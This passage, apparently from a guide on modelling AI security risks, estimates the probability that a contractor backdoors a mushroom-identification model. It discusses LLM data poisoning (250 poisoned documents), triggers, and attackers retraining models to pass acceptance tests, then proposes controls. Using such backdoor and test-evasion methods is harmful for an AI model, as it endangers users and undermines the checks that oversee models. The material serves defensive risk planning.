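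Such extremes are unlikely if the errors are independent, because some will partly cancel out. Suppose the team is 90 per cent sure that each of the three small factors is within a factor of three of its estimate. Multiplying all the lowest or all the highest values would move the result by a factor of 27. But if the errors are independent and spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the 90 per cent range extends only about a factor of 6.7 either way, from roughly 5 in a million to 2 in 10,000. The average over that range is about 6 in 100,000, nearly twice the figure in the table, because the high values raise the average more than the low ones reduce it. A team that only multiplies its best guesses may therefore understate the expected risk.

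### When steps share a cause

Multiplying the steps' probabilities is correct only if each one is conditional on the steps before it. This is easy to get wrong when one circumstance affects several steps. For example, BadMushroom might be acting out of a private grudge, or a rival company might be paying him. A rival company could also pay an accomplice to find a death cap and choose a spot where the app's users pick mushrooms.

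Suppose one hostile developer in ten has such a backer. With a backer, the chance that someone places a trigger is 0.55, and the chance that a user then eats the mushroom is 0.32. Without one, the chances are 0.05 and 0.02. Averaged over all hostile developers, these come to exactly the 0.1 and 0.05 in the table. But the chance that both steps happen is

$$0.1 \times 0.55 \times 0.32 + 0.9 \times 0.05 \times 0.02 = 0.0185,$$

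whereas multiplying the averages gives only 0.005. The risk for the whole path rises to about 12 in 100,000, nearly four times the original estimate.

The 0.05 is wrong because it averages over all hostile developers. The last step concerns only the cases in which someone has placed a trigger, and more than half of those involve a backer. The right figure for the cases with a trigger is 0.185. An expert who sees only the line "a user scans the mushroom and eats it" could easily give the wrong average, which is a practical reason to settle the attacker's motive before estimating anything.

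Murray and colleagues handle shared causes with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which factors influence which others. A box for "has a backer" would have arrows to the last two steps. Their own models leave out some links of this kind. For example, they don't allow for the possibility that more attackers will try when success becomes more likely.

### Many paths to the same death

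Three in 100,000 sounds reassuring, but it covers only one way for one app to poison someone. If there were 40 equally likely ways for an attacker to do it, and no two could happen in the same project, their probabilities would add up to 0.00126, or about 1 in 800. Paths that can happen together need a different formula, because simple addition would count some projects twice. For independent paths with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_k$, the chance that at least one succeeds is

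$$1 - (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_k).$$

When the probabilities are as small as these, adding them gives almost the same answer as the formula. But for two paths at 0.6 each, adding gives 1.2, which is impossible for a probability, while the formula gives 0.84.

When several attack paths share a step, the team should count that step once and combine only what follows it. BadMushroom could train the detector to misname death caps or to overlook them, but either way he has to hold the job first. If a hostile developer holds that job in 1 per cent of projects, the risk from hostile developers cannot exceed 1 per cent, however many attacks he could try.

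The total should also include ordinary error. Suppose, again with an invented figure, that an honest model's mistake leads to a poisoning in 1 project in 200. If the team sorts projects by the cause of the first poisoning, the categories don't overlap and their probabilities can be added. Ordinary error is then about 160 times as likely as the backdoor, so halving the backdoor risk reduces the total by only 0.3 per cent.

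The list of paths will also be incomplete. Risk modellers can add a "leak" term, a probability for paths that nobody has thought of, but Murray and colleagues set theirs to zero to keep the first models simple. Their totals therefore leave out anything missing from the diagram, and experiments with fault trees suggest that experts reading the diagram would miss many of the omissions.

The number of projects also matters. A risk of 3 in 100,000 may be too small for MushroomAI to consider, but an app store with 10,000 similar apps would have about a 27 per cent chance of at least one such poisoning. This assumes that the projects are independent, which they would not be if one hostile contractor worked for many of them.

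### What 250 poisoned documents change

A laboratory result can replace a guess about one of the steps. For example, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor in a language model during pretraining, when the model learns from a huge collection of mostly public text. The study came from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

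Earlier work assumed that the attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training text, such as 0.1 per cent. Souly and colleagues trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The documents were meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, 0.1 per cent of the text would have meant about 155,000 poisoned documents of the same average length.

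They found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, a later stage that uses much smaller datasets. One model learned to refuse harmful requests unless they contained the trigger. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack worked, even when the number of clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000. The model's scores on ordinary benchmarks hardly changed.

For an outsider who wants to poison a language model through the web, the attack has at least four steps:

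1. The poisoned documents get into the training data.
2. The model learns the backdoor from them.
3. The backdoor survives the later training that turns the model into a usable assistant.
4. Someone uses the trigger to do harm.

The study raises the estimated probability that the model learns the backdoor. An analyst who had put it at 0.01 for an attacker with only 250 documents might now put it at 0.95 for a simple backdoor in a model of the sizes tested, which makes the whole path 95 times as likely. The analyst may also raise the estimated number of possible attackers, since far more people can write 250 documents than 155,000.

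The likelihood of the other three steps remains unknown. Anthropic argues that attackers' main difficulty was already getting their material into the training data, and points out that anyone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors survive realistic later training, and in one of their experiments more training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor. If the chance of survival could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.9, the final estimate is uncertain by a factor of 90, however precise the laboratory result. It is also unclear whether 250 documents would be enough for larger models or for behaviour more complicated than producing gibberish.

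None of this changes the five numbers for BadMushroom. The attacker already controls the training data, and Dridi and colleagues have shown that their detector learns the backdoor. The figure of 250 doesn't apply either, because a mushroom detector learns from labelled photographs. The study behind that figure still suggests that a team considering poisoned photographs should ask how many photographs an attacker needs to poison, as well as what percentage.

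### False precision and attackers who adapt

The estimate of 0.0000315 looks like a measurement because it has three significant figures, but it comes from guesses. One of them, the share of hostile developers, could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. In contrast, the US aviation regulator requires that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours, and engineers can check a design against that limit using long records of component failures. No such record exists for sabotaged models. Even in cybercrime, Murray and colleagues found that attackers and victims publish little, particularly about failed attacks. Publishing a range instead of a single figure helps, but the range still depends on the same people's judgement.

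Murray and colleagues reply that numbers let experts find exactly where they disagree. Another analyst might think that hostile developers are a tenth as common as the table assumes (0.001), but that users are ten times as likely to eat the mushroom (0.5). Both analysts get 3 in 100,000, so they would seem to agree if they discussed only the total or called the risk "low". But the first analyst has more reason to worry about who gets the contract, and the second about how readily people trust the app. They could settle part of the dispute by asking users what they do after the app names a mushroom.

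A team can also use the numbers to rank controls when the total is unreliable. Halving any factor halves the path's probability, so the team can compare two controls on the same path by how much each reduces its factor and what it costs, without knowing how many developers are hostile. Deciding whether to spend money on preventing backdoors or ordinary errors does require an estimate of how many are hostile.

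Adaptation is a more serious problem for the ranking because BadMushroom, unlike a worn valve, can respond to a new test. If the manager adds a minimum score for each class to the acceptance test and this halves the chance of acceptance, the estimated risk also falls by half. But BadMushroom will probably see the new minimum in the contract and can retrain the model until it passes. If that brings the chance of acceptance back up to 0.8, the control has reduced the risk by only 11 per cent. The team should therefore estimate each control's effect against an attacker who knows about it. A control that the attacker can't easily work around may deserve a higher rank than one that reduces the risk more at first.

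Murray and colleagues say that the cyber models do not cover new defences in any detail, and that analysts will have to keep revising or replacing the models as criminals change their methods. A numerical forecast can show when revision is due, because it is much easier to refute than a forecast of a "significant" increase. If a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and the recorded damage stays the same, something in the model is probably wrong. The mushroom estimate is too small to check this way, since even 10,000 projects would most likely produce no poisoning of this kind.

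Uncertainty in an estimate matters most when a rule depends on it. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, argue that limits on acceptable AI risk should be quantitative and should not rest on capability tests alone. They recommend Bayesian networks, partly because these show the uncertainty and can be updated with new evidence. Suppose MushroomAI accepted a backdoor risk of up to 1 in 10,000 projects. The figure in the table would be well below that limit, but given the threefold uncertainty in the three small factors, there would be about a 16 per cent chance that the true risk was above it. Including the paid accomplice would push the best estimate itself over the limit.

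## Using scenarios in a security plan

Once a team has a scenario and a rough idea of its likelihood, someone must decide how much to spend on defending against it. American officials and their critics argued about this for years after the 11 September 2001 attacks. Some thought the government had failed to imagine specific attacks, while others thought it was imagining too many.

### The case against movie plots

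In *Terrorists Don't Do Movie Plots*, Schneier (2005) complained that American officials were defending the country against film plots instead of against terrorism in general. He argued that a call to protect the Super Bowl stirs more fear than a call to defend against terrorism, so specific plots attract money. Officials also want to do something visible, and they know that if terrorists attack a chemical plant, the public will ask in hindsight why nobody protected chemical plants. Tunnel managers can switch off mobile phone service in their own tunnel and feel they have done their job, even if the bomb goes off in another one.

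He then argues that a defence against one plot works only if the planners guess the plot correctly. If they spend billions on guarding subways and the terrorists bomb a bus, they have wasted the money. Guarding the subways may even push terrorists towards buses. No large country can guard every crowded place. Schneier would rather fund intelligence and investigation, which can stop terrorists whatever they are planning, and emergency response, which limits the damage from any attack. In a post about Hurricane Katrina the same month, he added that emergency response also reduces suffering after natural disasters.

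Specific plots attract attention. For example, students in a study by Tversky and Kahneman rated a killing as more likely when its description included a motive. But the cost of preparing for the wrong attack varies widely. Guarding subways costs billions and doesn't protect buses. Storing a copy of MushroomAI's March dataset costs almost nothing, and the copy would help expose several kinds of tampering.

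The argument about shifting targets also depends on the attacker. Schneier's terrorists don't care whether they blow up a bus or a theatre. BadMushroom has one contract with one company, so he can't easily move to a less guarded target, though he can change his method. *Adaptation by Intelligent Adversaries to Defensive Measures* (Jackson, Frelinger and colleagues, 2018) lists the ways an attacker can respond to a new defence, which include switching tactics, hiding from the defence, attacking it directly and tolerating its effects. Retraining a model until it passes a stricter acceptance test would count as hiding.

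Critics have made similar arguments about computer security. The Mercatus Center's *Beyond Cyber-Doom* compares stories of catastrophic cyber-attacks with the history of technology, war and disasters. It concludes that the stories are unrealistic and reflect an old fear of technology getting out of control. That criticism hardly applies to the mushroom story, which ends with one death rather than the collapse of a country.

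### A failure of imagination

The 9/11 Commission found that the US government had failed in imagination, policy, capabilities and management, and it considered the failure of imagination the most important. It wanted agencies to exercise imagination routinely, because finding one expert who could picture an aircraft as a weapon would not be enough. On this view, a company that refuses to write attack stories repeats the government's mistake.

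But officials had already imagined something close to the plot. The Commission's chapter *Foresight — and Hindsight* describes a July 1995 intelligence estimate that predicted terrorist attacks inside the United States and named civil aviation as vulnerable, along with the White House, Wall Street, power grids and sports arenas. The Federal Aviation Administration had also considered suicide hijackings. In a passage that Schneier quoted in July 2005, the Commission complained that the country's leaders had not understood how serious the threat was.

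MushroomAI would have been in a similar position in 2023. Gu and colleagues had described a malicious trainer six years earlier, so somebody only needed to connect that attack with the contract the manager was about to sign.

Schneier (2009), in *How Science Fiction Writers Can Help, or Hurt, Homeland Security*, rejects the Commission's charge. He blames the FBI for failures of central coordination and local control, and thinks the attackers were also lucky. In his view, more imagination produces more movie plots, which make people overestimate the risks without making them safer.

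Schneier draws on four experiments by Magne Jørgensen, who studied how software engineers assess their projects. Jørgensen concluded, with many caveats, that more risk analysis can make engineers more optimistic. One possible explanation is that they feel more in control of risks they have studied. Another is that they think of severe risks first and manageable ones later, and the later ones are easier to remember. Schneier expects the opposite with terrorism, because the later ideas are the most outlandish and make people feel helpless. This is plausible, but Jørgensen's experiments didn't test it because they only covered software projects.

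A manager at MushroomAI might become too confident after a long session on delays and badly labelled photographs, or too worried about sabotage after a session that ended with BadMushroom. If people give extra weight to the last idea in a session, it would make sense to end with the most important threat.

Schneier accepts that brainstorming scenarios can produce new insights and objects only to relying on it too much, so his position is compatible with much of what the Commission wanted. A company can write the BadMushroom story to find its weak points, then spend most of its security budget on measures that would help even if BadMushroom did not exist.

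### Deciding which threats need their own defence

Some threats still need their own defence, and *Emerging Threats and Security Planning* (Jackson and Frelinger, 2009), a paper from the RAND research institute, proposes a way to identify them. Planners first ask whether a novel threat is a "niche threat" that existing security efforts can deal with. They consider it separately if it is unusual enough, if it reveals a significant new vulnerability, or if it is too likely or too harmful to count as a lesser version of something they already guard against. They then rank the remaining threats by how easily attackers could carry them out, and give the easiest the most attention.

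RAND's *Evaluating Novel Threats to the Homeland* (2008) applied much the same reasoning to drones and cruise missiles. It asked when an attacker would prefer these weapons to other options, classed them as a niche threat, and looked for defences that would also protect against other attacks. According to SpaceNews, the study favoured law enforcement and limits on the spread of the technology over sensors and interceptors, which it considered too costly for a threat of this size.

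In the mushroom scenario, the answer to the first question differs between parts of the story. MushroomAI can deal with malware in the delivered file through ordinary precautions for unknown software. Backups and change records, which a careful company keeps anyway, would reveal altered labels. But the company checks its trained model only with an accuracy test, which the backdoored model passes. The backdoor therefore reveals a significant new vulnerability, so the second question applies to it.

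BadMushroom can plant the backdoor easily, but poisoning someone with it is much harder because that also requires an accomplice and a stranger who falls victim by chance. Schneier similarly argued in 2009 that terrorist plots are much harder to carry out than they appear on television.

The attacker's alternatives make the poisoning look even less attractive. A rival company that wanted to embarrass MushroomAI could download the app, photograph death caps until the app got one wrong, and send the result to a newspaper. Even without the backdoor, the model missed 18.5 per cent of death caps in the test photographs. At that rate, four independent photographs would give the rival a better than even chance of at least one miss, without a contractor or a trigger. The backdoor suits a blackmailer better, because blackmail doesn't require poisoning anyone.

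The rule would therefore rank the blackmail version above the poisoning that Dridi and colleagues describe. But ranking by ease ignores how much worse a death is than a ransom demand, and ease can change quickly. Souly and colleagues' finding that 250 documents can plant a backdoor made poisoning a language model look much easier. The ranking also leaves out ordinary error, because it has no attacker.

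### From the roadmap to a list of jobs

A company can use a scenario in its security plan by giving each stage a control, an owner and a test of whether the control works. The table does this for the seven stages of the mushroom roadmap. Dridi and colleagues call for a trustworthy third party and stronger defences against backdoors, but they don't match controls to stages, so the table's entries are suggestions and not part of their scenario.

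| Stage | Control | Owner | Test | What else it helps with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Project start | Check the contractor's references, and require copies of the data and baseline on fixed dates | Manager and lawyer | Request one delivery early and check that it is complete | Careless work, disputes, a contractor that goes out of business |
| 2. Data and baseline | Keep a dated copy of every photograph, with a record of who took it and who labelled it | The company's data engineer | Change ten labels in a spare copy and see whether a comparison finds them | Poisoning by outsiders, accidental deletion |
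| 3. Backdoor preparation | Train an independent baseline on the March copy | A second contractor | Train it twice and note how much the class scores vary | Poor training by an honest contractor |
| 4. Backdoor training | Check a sample of the labels in the final dataset | An independent mushroom expert | Slip known errors into the sample | Poisoning by outsiders, honest labelling errors |
| 5. Delivery | Open the model file on an isolated computer | IT staff | Use a harmless file that tries to contact the internet | Malware from any source |
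| 5. Delivery | Set minimum scores for each class, with the heaviest penalty for deadly mistakes, on photographs the contractor has never held | A tester outside the project | Submit a deliberately weak model | Ordinary error |
| 5. Delivery | Run a backdoor scanner made for detectors | An outside specialist | Plant harmless backdoors in copies of the baseline | Backdoors planted by other people |
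| 6. App release | Tell users never to eat a mushroom on the app's word, and stop calling any species "edible" | App designer | Watch people use the app and ask what they would do next | Ordinary error, tampering with the app |
| 7. Use | Keep the photographs behind reported mistakes, and prepare to withdraw a model quickly | Support manager | Send in an invented report and time the response | Ordinary error, later attacks |

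None of the owners works for the contractor. BadMushroom would gladly volunteer for several of these jobs, especially the baseline.

The label check is promising because each poisoned photograph shows a death cap under the name of an edible species, and a mushroom expert has a chance of noticing that. A reviewer looking for strange marks could easily miss the trigger, because Dridi and colleagues made it blend in with the mushroom's own colours.

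If $N$ photographs include $m$ false labels and the expert checks $s$ of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false label is

$$1 - \frac{\binom{N-m}{s}}{\binom{N}{s}}.$$

Suppose a dataset of 1,000 photographs contains 20 death caps labelled as edible species, and the expert recognises every death cap. Checking 100 photographs gives an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one. If 600 of the photographs have labels for edible species, checking 100 of those raises the chance to about 98 per cent. The expert doesn't need to know which species BadMushroom chose, only that calling a deadly mushroom edible is the worst mistake. Real experts would do somewhat worse, because some species are hard to tell apart in photographs.

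Backdoor scan results need more careful interpretation. The best-known scanners are designed for models that give each picture one label. Dridi and colleagues' trigger also changes position between photographs, which they think would make it harder to detect with tools that look for fixed patterns. Suppose 1 per cent of delivered models contain a backdoor, and a scanner for detectors catches 60 per cent of them but raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of clean models. A clean scan lowers the chance of a backdoor only from 1 per cent to about 0.4 per cent. An alarm raises it to about 11 per cent, so the manager should compare the datasets before accusing anyone.

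### What to buy first

MushroomAI should start with controls that also help against other attackers or ordinary error. Under the invented figures used earlier, ordinary error poisons someone in 1 project in 200, and the backdoor does so in about 3 in 100,000. A perfect scanner could prevent only the backdoor poisonings. A warning that stopped one in five people who would otherwise eat the mushroom would prevent a fifth of both kinds, about 32 times as many poisonings as the scanner. Even if ordinary error were ten times rarer, the warning would still prevent more than three times as many.

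It is unclear whether people would heed the warning. A line of small print under the word "edible" probably does little, so the table lists watching people use the app as a task for the designer.

The isolated computer, the dated copies of the data and the acceptance test on unseen photographs belong near the top of the list too. They are fairly cheap, and each would help with problems unrelated to BadMushroom. The independent baseline comes next because it requires a second training run but gives the manager something to compare the class scores with.

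The scanner and more thorough vetting can wait. Vetting is a weak control against a contractor with a good record, as the ByteDance case suggests.

A careful BadMushroom might get past most of the cheaper controls, so some companies should also buy the specific controls. An app store that planned to build one detector into thousands of apps would have a much stronger reason to pay for a scanner than MushroomAI does.

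### Rehearsing the scenario

Organisations also use scenarios for practice. In a tabletop exercise, participants hear about an invented incident in instalments and discuss what they would do. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, held exercises on AI security incidents with private companies in June and September 2024. In January 2025 it published a playbook, informed by both exercises, on how companies and agencies should share information about such incidents.

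The exercise produced a playbook, but that doesn't show that the participants would now handle an incident better. To test this, CISA could give the same invented incident to teams that had done the exercise and teams that had not, and compare their decisions.

An exercise for MushroomAI could start in February 2025 with a call from a hospital about a poisoning. The players would not know whether sabotage or ordinary error had caused it. They would have to decide whether to withdraw the app, whom to tell and which records to examine, and they would soon find out whether anyone had kept the March dataset. Most of these decisions are the same whatever the cause, so the exercise would be useful even if the company was never sabotaged. It would also include an investigation, which the published story lacks.

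Banks in Europe go further and have people carry out the scenarios. Under TIBER-EU, a framework that the European Central Bank published in 2018, threat intelligence specialists study who might attack a particular institution and how. They use this research to write scenarios, which a red team tries against the institution's live systems while only a few of its staff know about the test. Afterwards the red team and the defenders review the results together, and the institution plans its repairs. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires selected financial firms to undergo such tests, normally at least every three years.

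The technical rules for these tests allow one scenario to be forward-looking and possibly fictional, while the others must reflect actual threats. This is a reasonable compromise between Schneier and the Commission, since it allows imagination but limits it to one scenario.

A live test gives direct evidence about an institution's defences on that occasion, because the red team either reaches its target or doesn't. It doesn't show whether the institution will suffer fewer successful attacks in later years, which is hard to measure when serious attacks are rare.

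### Scenarios in the EU's Code of Practice

Some AI developers have promised to write scenarios. The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025 as a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones, so it does not cover a detector for five kinds of mushroom.

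Developers who sign the chapter agree to identify the systemic risks of each model. They must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyber-attacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk they identify, they develop a suitable number of scenarios, in suitable detail, and use them to model the risk. The Code largely leaves the form of the scenarios to the developer, so one company could write detailed stories with personas and dates, while another could describe little more than an attacker, a capability and a harm.

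Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. Companies that signed committed to writing scenarios, but their signatures don't show whether those scenarios have changed any decision about a model.

### Keeping the story honest

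A plan based on a single attacker is likely to overlook other people who could cause harm. MushroomAI should write several personas, including some who mean no harm. One might be a labeller who has 500 photographs to finish by Friday and guesses at the difficult ones. Another might be a designer who shortens the safety warning to fit a small screen. Either could contribute to a death even if nobody attacks the system, and including them would make the team examine its own procedures as well as the contractor's.

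Each claim in the story should have a source or a note saying it is a guess. Brookings (2020), a think tank, uses "futurethink" to mean policymakers' use of fictional scenarios to predict the effects of AI and other new technologies. It recommends that they make ideas inspired by fiction explicit, seek expert contributions and build existing threats into their scenarios. In the mushroom case, the scores on clean photographs come from an experiment, while the physical trigger is untested and the accomplice is fictional. A manager who saw these notes beside each stage would know which claims to check before spending money on them.

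A second team should look for attack paths that the scenario misses. People tend to overlook what a diagram leaves out, so this team should read a description of the system and write its own list of threats before it reads the scenario.

The order of work also matters, because vivid details can make a weak scenario look likely. *Putting the Lid on the Devil's Toy Box* (Fox, 2018), a master's thesis on emerging threats to the United States, describes a procedure in which a team brainstorms short scenario outlines, has them red-teamed, and ranks them before adding detail. The team then writes up the top dozen in detail and ranks them again. Because the added detail could distort the second ranking, a team that follows this procedure should keep the first scores and ask why any scenario has moved up. Fox also cautions that the final ranking is not a justification for a budget.

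Finally, the scenario needs a review date. RAND classed drones as a niche threat in 2008, but cheap armed drones are now common in war, so a planner could not safely rely on that judgement. MushroomAI might review its scenario every six months, and whenever it changes contractor, retrains the model on users' photographs or learns of a confirmed backdoor attack on a deployed model.

A control with no fixed date may last only as long as the story behind it frightens people. In 2005, Schneier noted that the US government was considering looser security rules for air passengers. He wrote that the danger had not changed, but the plots behind the rules no longer gripped people as they had in the months after the September 11 attacks.
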